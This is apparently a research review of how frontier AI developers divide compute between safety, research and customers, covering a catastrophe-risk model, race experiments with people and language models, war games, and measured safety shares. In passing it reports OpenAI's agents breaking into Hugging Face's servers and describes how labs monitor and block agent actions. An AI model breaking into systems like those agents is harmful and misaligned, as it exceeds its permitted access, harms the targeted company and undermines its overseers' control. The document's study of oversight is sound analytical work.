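$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 0.086\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

The first term in the bracket is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer finds out from models already in use. The second term is learning that does need compute, and it has diminishing returns. A year at the 5 percent share adds 1.03 to the stock and removes about 64 percent of the danger at every later level of capability.

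Danger comes from two sources. State risk builds up every month that a model of a given capability exists. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. The monthly rate of catastrophe is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

where $h$ measures state risk and $k$ measures step risk. A developer that moves half as fast spends twice as long at each level and doubles its state risk there, before any benefit from extra knowledge. Its step risk does not change.

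Adding up $\lambda$ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. At full speed this probability is 75 percent, so $H$ is 1.39. Gan assumes that half of this hazard is state risk and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of capability development. At full speed, that second half takes only about the last 3 months.

### What a service budget buys

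Gan measures the value of customer services by the square root of their quantity, adjusted for the quality of the models. A customer who has plenty of service therefore loses less from a small cut than one who has little. If the customer share falls from 45 percent to $i$ and research keeps its share, customer services lose a fraction $1 - \sqrt{i/0.45}$ of their value.

In the main example, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth of services. Their share of compute then falls to

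$$i = 0.45 \times (1 - 0.115)^2 \approx 0.352$$

Research keeps 50 percent and safety gets the remaining 14.77 percent. This almost triples the safety share, but learning speeds up much less:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{14.77}{5}} \approx 1.36$$

Even so, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent, without delaying any capability. A 36 percent increase in learning has a large effect because knowledge accumulates for 18 months and reduces danger exponentially. By the end of the takeoff period, the developer faces 43 percent less danger from the same model than it would have with a 5 percent safety share.

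### Customers or capability research

The regulator could instead take the extra safety compute from capability research. Customers would keep their share but wait longer for better models. Each percentage point taken from research delays completion by 0.11 months. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the developer also spends longer at each level. The first effect is larger in the baseline, so a point taken from research reduces cumulative hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

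Delay also has a downside, and its size depends on what happens after the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its chips. If all of those chips can serve customers, the customer share can jump to 95 percent of compute, with 5 percent left for safety, and each month of delay postpones that jump. But the developer may be unable to use those chips this way, because they suit training better than serving or because customers do not want that much service. If customers can never use more than 45 percent of compute, reaching the end of the takeoff period adds little to their services, and the downside of delay is much smaller.

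The table compares the options once the safety share reaches 14.77 percent. It converts Gan's figures into percentages of the services that customers would have received during a full-speed takeoff period.

| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Fall in cumulative hazard | Services lost | Fall in hazard per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if all freed chips can serve customers | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
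| Capability research, if customers can use only 45% of chips | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

The break-even point is 63.5 percent. If customers can use more than that share of compute after the takeoff period, the chips for safety should come from those that serve customers. If customers can use less, some should also come from research.

This threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses value. If value rises with the fourth root of quantity instead of the square root, the threshold is 240 percent, so research should give up chips however many customers can use, because customers' share cannot exceed 100 percent. If value rises with quantity to the power 0.75, the threshold is 42.9 percent, and customers should give up the chips even if they could never use more than 45 percent. Gan cites estimates of short-run demand for AI services that imply value levels off very quickly, which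 favours taking chips from research. Demand may respond more to price over several years, which would weaken the case for doing so.

A developer's starting split of compute also matters, because one percentage point is a smaller proportional cut to a large research programme and so delays it less. In the model, extra safety compute should come from research if research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, however much customers can use, and from customers if research starts with less than 42 percent. Anthropic's 2026 accounts put at least 73 percent of compute spending outside paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73 percent also includes free users and some safety work, so the company's research share could be below 64 percent.

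Larger sacrifices also favor taking compute from research, because each further point customers lose is worth more to them. Once the service budget exceeds 30.2 percent, the next point should come from research even if customers could use all the freed chips.

At the 11.5 percent budget, the choice of who gives up compute makes only a modest difference. If customers can use at most 45 percent of chips, the best fixed division gives them the full 45 percent, safety 14.3 percent and research 40.7 percent. This division lowers the catastrophe probability to 54.8 percent, compared with 57.7 percent when only customers give up compute, and delays capability by at most 1.2 months.

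### Why early safety work is worth more

Changing the safety share over time helps more. The regulator can take extra compute from customers early in the takeoff period and return it later, so that their total loss stays at 11.5 percent. The table shows the best results Gan's computer search found when research stays at 50 percent throughout. The months are calculated from his formula for capability.

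| Safety share over the takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for the first 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, from more than a third at first to 5% by month 15 | 51.0% |

Knowledge protects only against danger that is still to come, which early on is almost all of it. Diverting compute early also takes less service from customers, because each percentage point covers fewer chips and worse models than it will later. The regulator can therefore gain more knowledge for the same loss to customers. By month 15, just before most of the danger arrives, the two-stage plan has produced as much knowledge as 22.7 months of learning at the 5 percent share, compared with 20.4 months' worth under the constant plan.

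The twelve-stage plan keeps safety's share above 5 percent for about 15 of the 18 months. Those months still count as early in terms of capability, because progress is slow at first and very fast at the end.

With this timing, taking chips from research as well would lower the probability by at most another 0.9 points at the same budget. The search did not prove that any of the plans is the best possible, so slightly better ones may exist.

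The case for early spending rests partly on Gan's assumption that monthly learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, not on the number of chips. Under this assumption, 10 percent at the start produces as much learning each month as 10 percent at the end, even though total compute grows eightfold in 18 months. If learning rises with the square root of the number of safety chips, this advantage of starting early disappears. The case then rests on the other two reasons, that early knowledge protects for longer and that early models are less useful to customers.

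Better AI could also make later safety research more productive. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown is most valuable late in the process, partly because smarter AI systems can then help make their successors safe. Gan finds that the safety share could rise relative to the customer share only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the takeoff period. He tests a threefold increase, just below that threshold. His baseline assumes that capability research becomes ten times as productive while the productivity of safety research stays the same. If AI helped both kinds of research equally, the best plan might put much more compute into safety near the end.

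### Borrowed judgements about danger

The 75 percent starting point comes from the AI Futures Project, which stresses that the number is highly uncertain and gives its figures "for the sake of example". Gan calls 75 percent the upper end of a range and also uses 25 percent. The twelve-stage plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 13.8 percent, or from 5 to 2.6 percent. It cuts cumulative hazard by almost half whatever the starting probability.

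The model also borrows its estimate of how useful safety research is, and this estimate matters more. The AI Futures Project estimates that outside assessors who limited each company's risk could lower the probability from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats this fall as the effect of an initial 12-month pause in capability research, during which safety work continues, and sets the rate of learning at 0.086 per month to reproduce it. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well and cannot provide evidence that it does. The twelve-stage plan would leave the probability at 58.1 percent if the pause had lowered it only to 50 percent, and at 43.2 percent if the pause had lowered it to 30 percent.

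Gan also lowers the productivity of safety research while keeping the underlying danger of AI unchanged. The probability at full speed then rises because the original 5 percent safety share achieves less. The next table shows the effect of raising the safety share to a constant 14.5 percent, with the extra compute taken from customers.

| Assumption about safety research | Full speed | Safety share of 14.5% |
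|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Learning depends on the number of chips | 59.2% | 35.2% |

The best constant division of compute is almost the same in every row, so a regulator could choose it without knowing how productive safety research is. But the regulator could not tell how much safety that division would produce. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan's earlier companion paper, concludes that a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk and a deadline only if it has a lower bound on how productive safety research is.

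If safety research falls below 16.3 percent of its baseline productivity, giving it a point of compute from capability research lowers risk by less than giving it a point from customers. Slowing capability research means spending more time at each capability level, and below this threshold the extra time adds more danger than the extra knowledge removes.

The assumption that half of learning needs no dedicated compute is also not based on measurement. If all learning needed compute, raising the safety share to 14.77 percent would increase learning by 72 percent instead of 36. If nine tenths of learning needed none, the increase would be only 7 percent. Time would then matter more than chips, so slowing research would be the cheaper way to gain safety, however much compute customers could use.

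Gan also assumes the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because advanced AI that is still under control helps make later systems safe. If a quarter of the final state risk remained and then declined as knowledge grew, the probability at full speed would be 95.6 percent. The 14.5 percent safety share would lower it to 84.7 percent.

The length of the takeoff period matters at least as much as the timing of safety work. If full speed took 36 months and still carried a 75 percent risk, the twelve-stage plan would lower that risk to 25.4 percent instead of 51.0 percent, because safety researchers would have twice as long to learn.

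### A shortage of chips

Suppose the developer has only half as many chips throughout but keeps its shares at 50, 5 and 45 percent. Under Gan's equations, research slows as if its share had halved, so the takeoff period lasts 22.1 months. Safety learning continues at the same monthly rate because it depends on the share. The catastrophe probability falls from 75 to about 66 percent.

If learning instead depends on the square root of the number of safety chips, the shortage slows the half of learning that needs compute. By the time the developer reaches a given level of capability, it has done as much of that learning as it would have without the shortage. Only the other half benefits from the extra time, so the probability falls from 59 to about 56 percent, a third of the earlier improvement.

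The benefit also depends on the developer protecting its safety share. In the version where learning depends on the share, cutting it from 5 to 2.5 percent during the shortage brings the probability back to about 75 percent and leaves safety research with a quarter of its original chips. In this model, scarcity makes development safer if the safety share falls by less than about half.

The calculation assumes that the whole frontier moves at the developer's speed, so it applies to an industry-wide shortage, not to a shortage at one company.

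### Rivals and enforcement

The allocation model represents a rival only through its 12-month limit on delays, which reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The limit never affects Gan's main results, since his plans delay capability by no more than 5.5 months even with a service budget six times as large.

Real rivals would respond, as they do in Gan's race model, which uses the same equations for capability, knowledge and danger. With a 25 percent safety share, the probability of catastrophe in that race is 53.6 percent. It would be about 46 percent in the allocation model if research stayed at 50 percent of compute. The race figure is probably higher because developers do more capability research when safety work makes each month less dangerous.

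The allocation model also leaves out money. In the model, compute doubles every six months even if the developer loses customers to a competitor, which is less realistic over a year and a half than over a few months.

Finally, the regulator in the model can see how the developer uses every chip and can enforce the chosen shares. In practice, a developer could relabel capability research as safety work, and the required safety share would then slow it down only a little. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix capability and safety work.

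Honest safety research can speed up capability too. In one test, Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of research compute. With a 14.5 percent safety share, the probability is 58.7 percent, only slightly higher than without this spillover. But faster progress also improves customer services, which leaves room in the budget for more safety compute. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use that room to lower the probability by another 5.4 percentage points.

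## Experiments in which people and language models race

In race models, competitors work out their best move and expect their rivals to do the same. Experiments can test how people behave when going faster brings both rewards and risks. Two studies published in 2026 use the same simple race, one with people and the other with language models. Both vary the danger of going fast but give every player the same resources, so they are more relevant to rivalry than to scarcity.

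### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. The two players divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a player who chose Safe then loses 1 point. Two Safe players therefore earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one player chooses Unsafe, that player earns 2.4 points and the other earns 0.6.

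The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so players never know which round is the last. Races last nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

A winner who chose Unsafe in any round risks a setback that wipes out all their earnings from the race. The risk is a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds faces a 20 percent risk. The loser faces no risk, and the winner's setback harms nobody else.

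The table shows a player's expected points, from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60 percent, two players do best if both stay Safe, but a player who expects the other to choose Unsafe earns more by choosing Unsafe too. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins a nine-round race by half a step, and the smallest lead wins everything, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Even at the 90 percent maximum, that one move carries a risk of only 10 percent and raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

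### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Players received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. The race prize was worth £2.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers detected no difference between 60 and 90 percent, although a true gap of about five percentage points in either direction would still fit the data. Before collecting data, they had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent. Players' willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

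The higher figure at 10 percent risk is hard to interpret. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. In a regression that adjusts for nationality and other traits, the differences between risk levels are not statistically significant.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 70 percent of the time. But some pairs may be more reckless than others from the start. When Fernández Domingos and Han used a model that allows for such differences, the odds ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

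The study's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. The next table, calculated from the researchers' fullest regression, shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe change when a player is one step further behind.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | +34% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | +8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | −16% |
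| Both Unsafe | −19% |

The 34 percent increase is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out each player's first move. After choosing Unsafe, players who were behind seem to have been less likely to choose it again than players who were ahead.

Selection could explain part of this pattern. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who prefer them tend to lead, which can hide any pressure on those who trail. An experimenter would have to give some players a head start at random to separate selection from pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han tested for effects of position and the rival's last move only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and they warn against treating either effect as causal.

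### How language models played

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each playing against a copy of itself. They compared the models' choices in the first five rounds with those of Fernández Domingos and Han's players.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
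| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models responded to risk very differently, which these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its average of 33 percent implies that it also mostly chose Safe when the maximum risk was 60 percent, where both players are better off if both choose Safe. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe 100 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 percent at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent at every risk level.

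Theory fits neither people nor most of the language models well. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn most. If players copy success readily, 99 percent of choices are Unsafe at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle risk and 2 percent at the highest. The researchers could match people's behaviour only by assuming that players copy success weakly and often choose at random.

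People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of the races into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people. Almost all of the Claude models' races fell into two patterns, both beginning with two Safe moves. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but about half of its races fit none of the eleven patterns.

A short description of the company's executive affected how the models played more than the stakes did. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulation of rival developers could therefore produce a reckless or a careful race depending on a sentence in the prompt.

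It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. The newer models may do much better, but they did not take the same test, so their Safe moves could reflect either a weighing of the risks or a preference for the word "safe".

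### Rank and the number of rivals

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when in last place. With a daring description, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on rank. As with people, ranks were not assigned at random.

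Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. Extra players also reduce everyone's income, because they divide the same 4 points per round. If all five players choose Safe, each receives 0.8 points and spends 1, so careful development loses 0.2 points per round, which is tiny compared with the prize of 100. This is the only part of either study in which players' resources shrink, and the number of rivals changes at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

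Being behind is the closest equivalent in these races to being short of resources. The comparison is loose, because a player in last place can make the same moves as the leader, while a developer with too few chips may be unable to match its rival's speed even if it abandons safety work altogether. The games also allow harm only to the winner, so they do not test whether people become more careful when a rival's mistake could ruin them too.

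### War games

A war game lets players negotiate, deceive each other and invent moves that aren't in the rules. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI, teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The organisers' 2024 account draws largely on the facilitators' experience of running the games.

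A role-playing exercise can reveal temptations and bargains that a two-choice game excludes. If a team playing a developer neglects safety to keep up with a rival, its members can explain why. But the facilitators decide much of what happens next, so the consequences reflect their beliefs about how hard safety is. Without comparable teams with more or fewer resources, nobody can tell whether a shortage caused the neglect.

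Later exercises with published results deal mainly with governments in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on games run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads players through an AI emergency. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. In the second, anyone can now download an equally capable model, and the government loses its leverage.

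Changing one condition between turns makes the exercise more like an experiment, but the officials faced the two situations in the same order, so they may have acted differently in the second turn partly because of what they had learned in the first. Neither RAND exercise has players divide a developer's chips or staff, so the results provide little evidence about what happens to safety work when those run short.

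Organisers could make war games easier to compare by controlling the referee. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a test of AI referees based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the developer, its rivals and a regulator, follow fixed scripts. The referee sets the difficulty of each move, and a 20-sided die with a repeatable sequence of rolls decides whether it succeeds. The software records the reasoning behind every ruling. Because the players' moves don't change, differences between runs come from the referee or the dice. A study of scarcity would instead need to fix the rulings and let the players choose their moves.

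### An experiment that varies the budget

The small fixed-budget contest, with its first safety formula, $s/(s+1)$, could serve as such an experiment. Each player would randomly receive either 20 or 90 tokens and divide them between speed and safety, with every 10 tokens counting as one unit. Players would repeat the race against new rivals until they had learned how it works.

Players receive random budgets, so both players in a pair may be poor, both may be rich, or only one may be poor. These cases correspond to an industry-wide shortage, plenty for everyone, and a shortage at one company. The table gives the predictions for the contest if players calculate perfectly.

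| Own tokens | Rival's tokens | Share spent on safety | Tokens spent on safety | Disaster risk if the player wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 90 | 41% | 8 | 55% |
| 90 | 20 | 48% | 43 | 19% |
| 90 | 90 | 33% | 30 | 25% |

As before, when both players are short of resources, the safety share and the risk both rise. A poor player also spends less on safety when the rival is rich. If managers instead cut safety first when resources run short, two poor players should spend a smaller share on safety than two rich ones, well below the predicted 50 percent.

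The experiment should also compare players who start with 20 tokens with players who start with 90 and lose 70 of them midway. After a cut, people may protect the spending they had planned on speed, even if they would have divided a small budget evenly from the start. In another version, a disaster would wipe out both players' earnings, which is closer to the harm that worries AI researchers.

A reliable answer would take more players than Fernández Domingos and Han's 2026 study, which had 49 to 70 pairs per group. About 90 pairs per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference, if safety shares vary between pairs as much as Unsafe choices varied between players in that study.

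Students or online workers might still divide tokens differently from people who run AI companies. Organisers could repeat the test as a war game with experienced managers, assigning budgets to teams at random and deciding in advance how the referee will rule. But the managers would risk only a few hours of play, without pressure from investors or from customers waiting for chips.

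## Measured shares of compute, staff and publications

Games and models can suggest how developers might treat safety under pressure, but they don't measure how much developers spend on it. Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which published a snapshot of its research compute in September 2026. Outsiders mostly have to judge other companies by their publications, reputation and occasional statements.

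### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The research and development total excludes chips that served customers.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three kinds of safety work in the measurement:

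- Alignment research tries to make models act as people intend.
- Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model.
- Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves.

Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it counted computing jobs that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. How much this lowers the safety share depends on how much of this mixed work there was. If it made up 10 percent of research compute, dividing it evenly between the two categories would raise the safety share from 6 to 11 percent.

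A share measured over a single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety experiments use 6 units of compute and everything else uses 94, including 50 for a large training run. If the run ends and its chips sit idle for a week, the safety share of compute in use rises from 6 to 12 percent, even though safety experiments still use 6 units.

Anthropic also cautions that safety research may need less compute than training frontier models. A study of how a finished model deceives its users can take months of a researcher's time but relatively few chips. The 6 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how much attention the company gives to safety, although it shows how much of the company's compute, its scarcest resource, goes to safety work.

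### The disputed 12 percent

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. Soni, Infobae and the Israeli newspaper Globes report that safety work used 12 percent of the compute for research carried out by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research used 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety's share.

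The first reading is more likely to be right, since several newsrooms reached it within about a day of the announcement and no other outlet shares EconoTimes's version. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also fits the first reading, because it gives a range of 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research being done". But it describes this as a share of Anthropic's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring", which drops the restriction to research compute and replaces research with monitoring.

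If the first reading is correct, safety's share of the research that people lead must be below 6 percent. When AI-led work takes a fraction $a$ of research compute, the share in the remaining work is

$$\frac{6 - 12a}{1 - a}\ \text{percent}$$

With $a$ at one quarter, this comes to 4 percent. That result would not show that Claude favors safety research more than Anthropic's staff do, because people may lead the largest training runs, which would increase their total and reduce safety's share of it.

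### From research compute to all compute

The prospectus gives a rough way to convert the July figure into a share of Anthropic's total compute spending. In the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of the company's compute and infrastructure spending went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and its own use of Claude. If 6 percent of that 66 percent went to safety, safety received about 4 percent of the total, or some $350 million in six months, which is roughly a seventh of the cost of serving paying customers.

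This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Spending is not proportional to chip time because chips vary in price. The company's own use of Claude includes work other than research, and the July week falls just outside the half-year.

The conversion also shows that safety's share of all compute can change without any decision about safety. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44 percent of compute spending. If these upper limits were the true shares and safety always got 6 percent of the compute customers did not use, safety's share of the total would have risen from 3.4 to 4.4 percent only because customers' share fell. At a company whose customers used a growing fraction of its chips, safety's share would fall instead.

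### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI will not bill customers for the added cost, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026).

It would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI devotes 20 percent of its compute to safety and Anthropic only 6. If the covered work uses 100 units, monitoring uses another 20, so it takes 20 of 120 units, or 16.7 percent, even within that work. Its share of the company's total depends on how much work it covers. If monitoring covers a fraction $m$ of all other compute use, its share of the total is

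$$\frac{0.2m}{1 + 0.2m}$$

| Other compute use covered by monitoring | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Monitoring also serves a different purpose from research. A monitor checks what an AI agent is doing and raises an alarm or stops it. In Gan's model, safety compute adds to a stock of safety knowledge that protects against later models. Monitoring can prevent harm today but adds little to that stock. It also takes more resources as the amount of monitored work grows. If OpenAI doubled its riskiest experiments, it would double the resources it spends monitoring them, and the increase would count as more safety work under a broad definition.

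The overhead can be understood as a safety tax, because it reduces how much work a team can do with a fixed number of chips. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute each experiment needs, the team can run 83 percent as many experiments (1/1.2). OpenAI therefore gives up about a sixth of the output of the covered work, unless it moves chips from other work.

Anthropic also monitors its agents, about 30,000 of which were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. It screens each action before the agent carries it out. Soni reports that it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor runs afterwards and flags one or two records in every thousand for closer study, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The examples of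 safety work given with the 6 percent figure don't include monitoring, so the compute used for monitoring may well be additional.

The overhead does not fulfil OpenAI's 2023 promise to give a fifth of its compute to alignment research, and the matching percentages are a coincidence.

### How to make the figures comparable

Anthropic argues that outsiders could check compute figures more easily than most other facts about AI research, and describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to the process (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. Until that monitoring begins, the 6 percent figure rests on Anthropic's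 own classification.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a more thorough procedure. Each company would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data. It would convert the chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals, and the company would describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capability research.

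To illustrate the format, Dean and Larsen invent a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, 4 percent on other research and 4 percent on safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse by customers. The rest mostly serves customers or stands idle. That company could truthfully report three different figures for safety:

- 4 percent of all compute, if it counts only research that does little for capability
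- 5.9 percent of research compute, if it changes the denominator
- 8 percent of all compute, if it counts the classifiers as well

The definition of capability research matters just as much. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's rule, as Soni describes it, concerns work that serves both aims equally. Some jobs that mainly improve safety but slightly improve capability might therefore count as safety under Anthropic's rule and as capability under Dean and Larsen's. Under their definition, the safety share for the same week at Anthropic could be less than 6 percent.

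Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, defend such strictness. They want a definition that a government or group of companies could use to slow AI progress, and a developer with a quota would be tempted to relabel capabilities work as safety. For that purpose, wrongly calling a safety project "capabilities" does less harm than the opposite mistake. They note that the most robust definition would count everything a company does as "capabilities", but this would leave no room for safety research. A definition built to withstand cheating therefore understates safety effort, and figures based on it don't measure how much a company cares about safety.

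Dean and Larsen consider their basic auditing procedure too easy to cheat, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead auditors. An error of that size might be tolerable when checking whether capability research takes 20 or 60 percent of compute, but it could make the measurement of a 6 percent safety share useless.

### Counting publications

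Publications are the easiest proxy to collect because anyone can do it without a company's help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) uses the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share of its output had changed.

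Anthropic's share fell clearly over the years, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke suggests that someone who looked only at recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equal. Google DeepMind ranks lower, but Finke advises readers to discount that gap because a paper in an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page.

The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year. If three of six posts in one year concerned safety, a 90 percent confidence interval for the safety share, based on that year alone, would run from about 15 to 85 percent. The fitted curve reduces the uncertainty by using data from neighbouring years, but the companies' intervals still overlap or nearly overlap.

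Readers of Finke's version on a discussion forum raised more serious objections. One pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place it publishes much of its safety research, so Anthropic's decline could partly reflect where it posts its work. Another noted that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to large language models, which it can publish freely, and that this lowers its safety share.

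The same reader objected that developers rarely publish research that would help rivals build stronger models. This secrecy can inflate safety's share of publications. If a laboratory with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects publishes half of the safety projects and 5 percent of the others, safety makes up 5 of its 9.5 expected publications, or 53 percent, although it accounts for only 10 percent of the projects. A developer that became more secretive about its capability research each year would therefore appear to care more about safety. Finke's rising curve for OpenAI could reflect either growing secrecy or a real change of priorities.

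Finke agrees that the count is only loosely connected to research effort. It also gives a two-page announcement the same weight as a year-long study. He proposes counting research papers instead of blog posts and weighting them by the number of authors, which would bring the measure closer to researchers' time. It would still miss any work that a company doesn't publish.

### Counting staff

Counting safety staff would avoid some of these problems, but dated, comparable figures are scarce. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Calculating the share who worked on safety would require knowing how many did, and under which definition.

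A developer's safety share of staff can also differ widely from its safety share of compute. A 6 percent share of research compute would correspond to 6 percent of research staff if safety researchers each used as much compute as other researchers, but to 16 percent if they each used a third as much. Anthropic's compute figure therefore cannot be treated as a share of staff, and a company that reported having 16 percent of its researchers on safety would not necessarily be doing more than one that reported using 6 percent of its research compute for it.

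Headcounts don't measure how well a company supports its staff. Finke says the safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to have more trouble than those elsewhere getting resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay from a few acquaintances, but it illustrates how two teams of the same size could accomplish very different amounts.

### Grades for conduct

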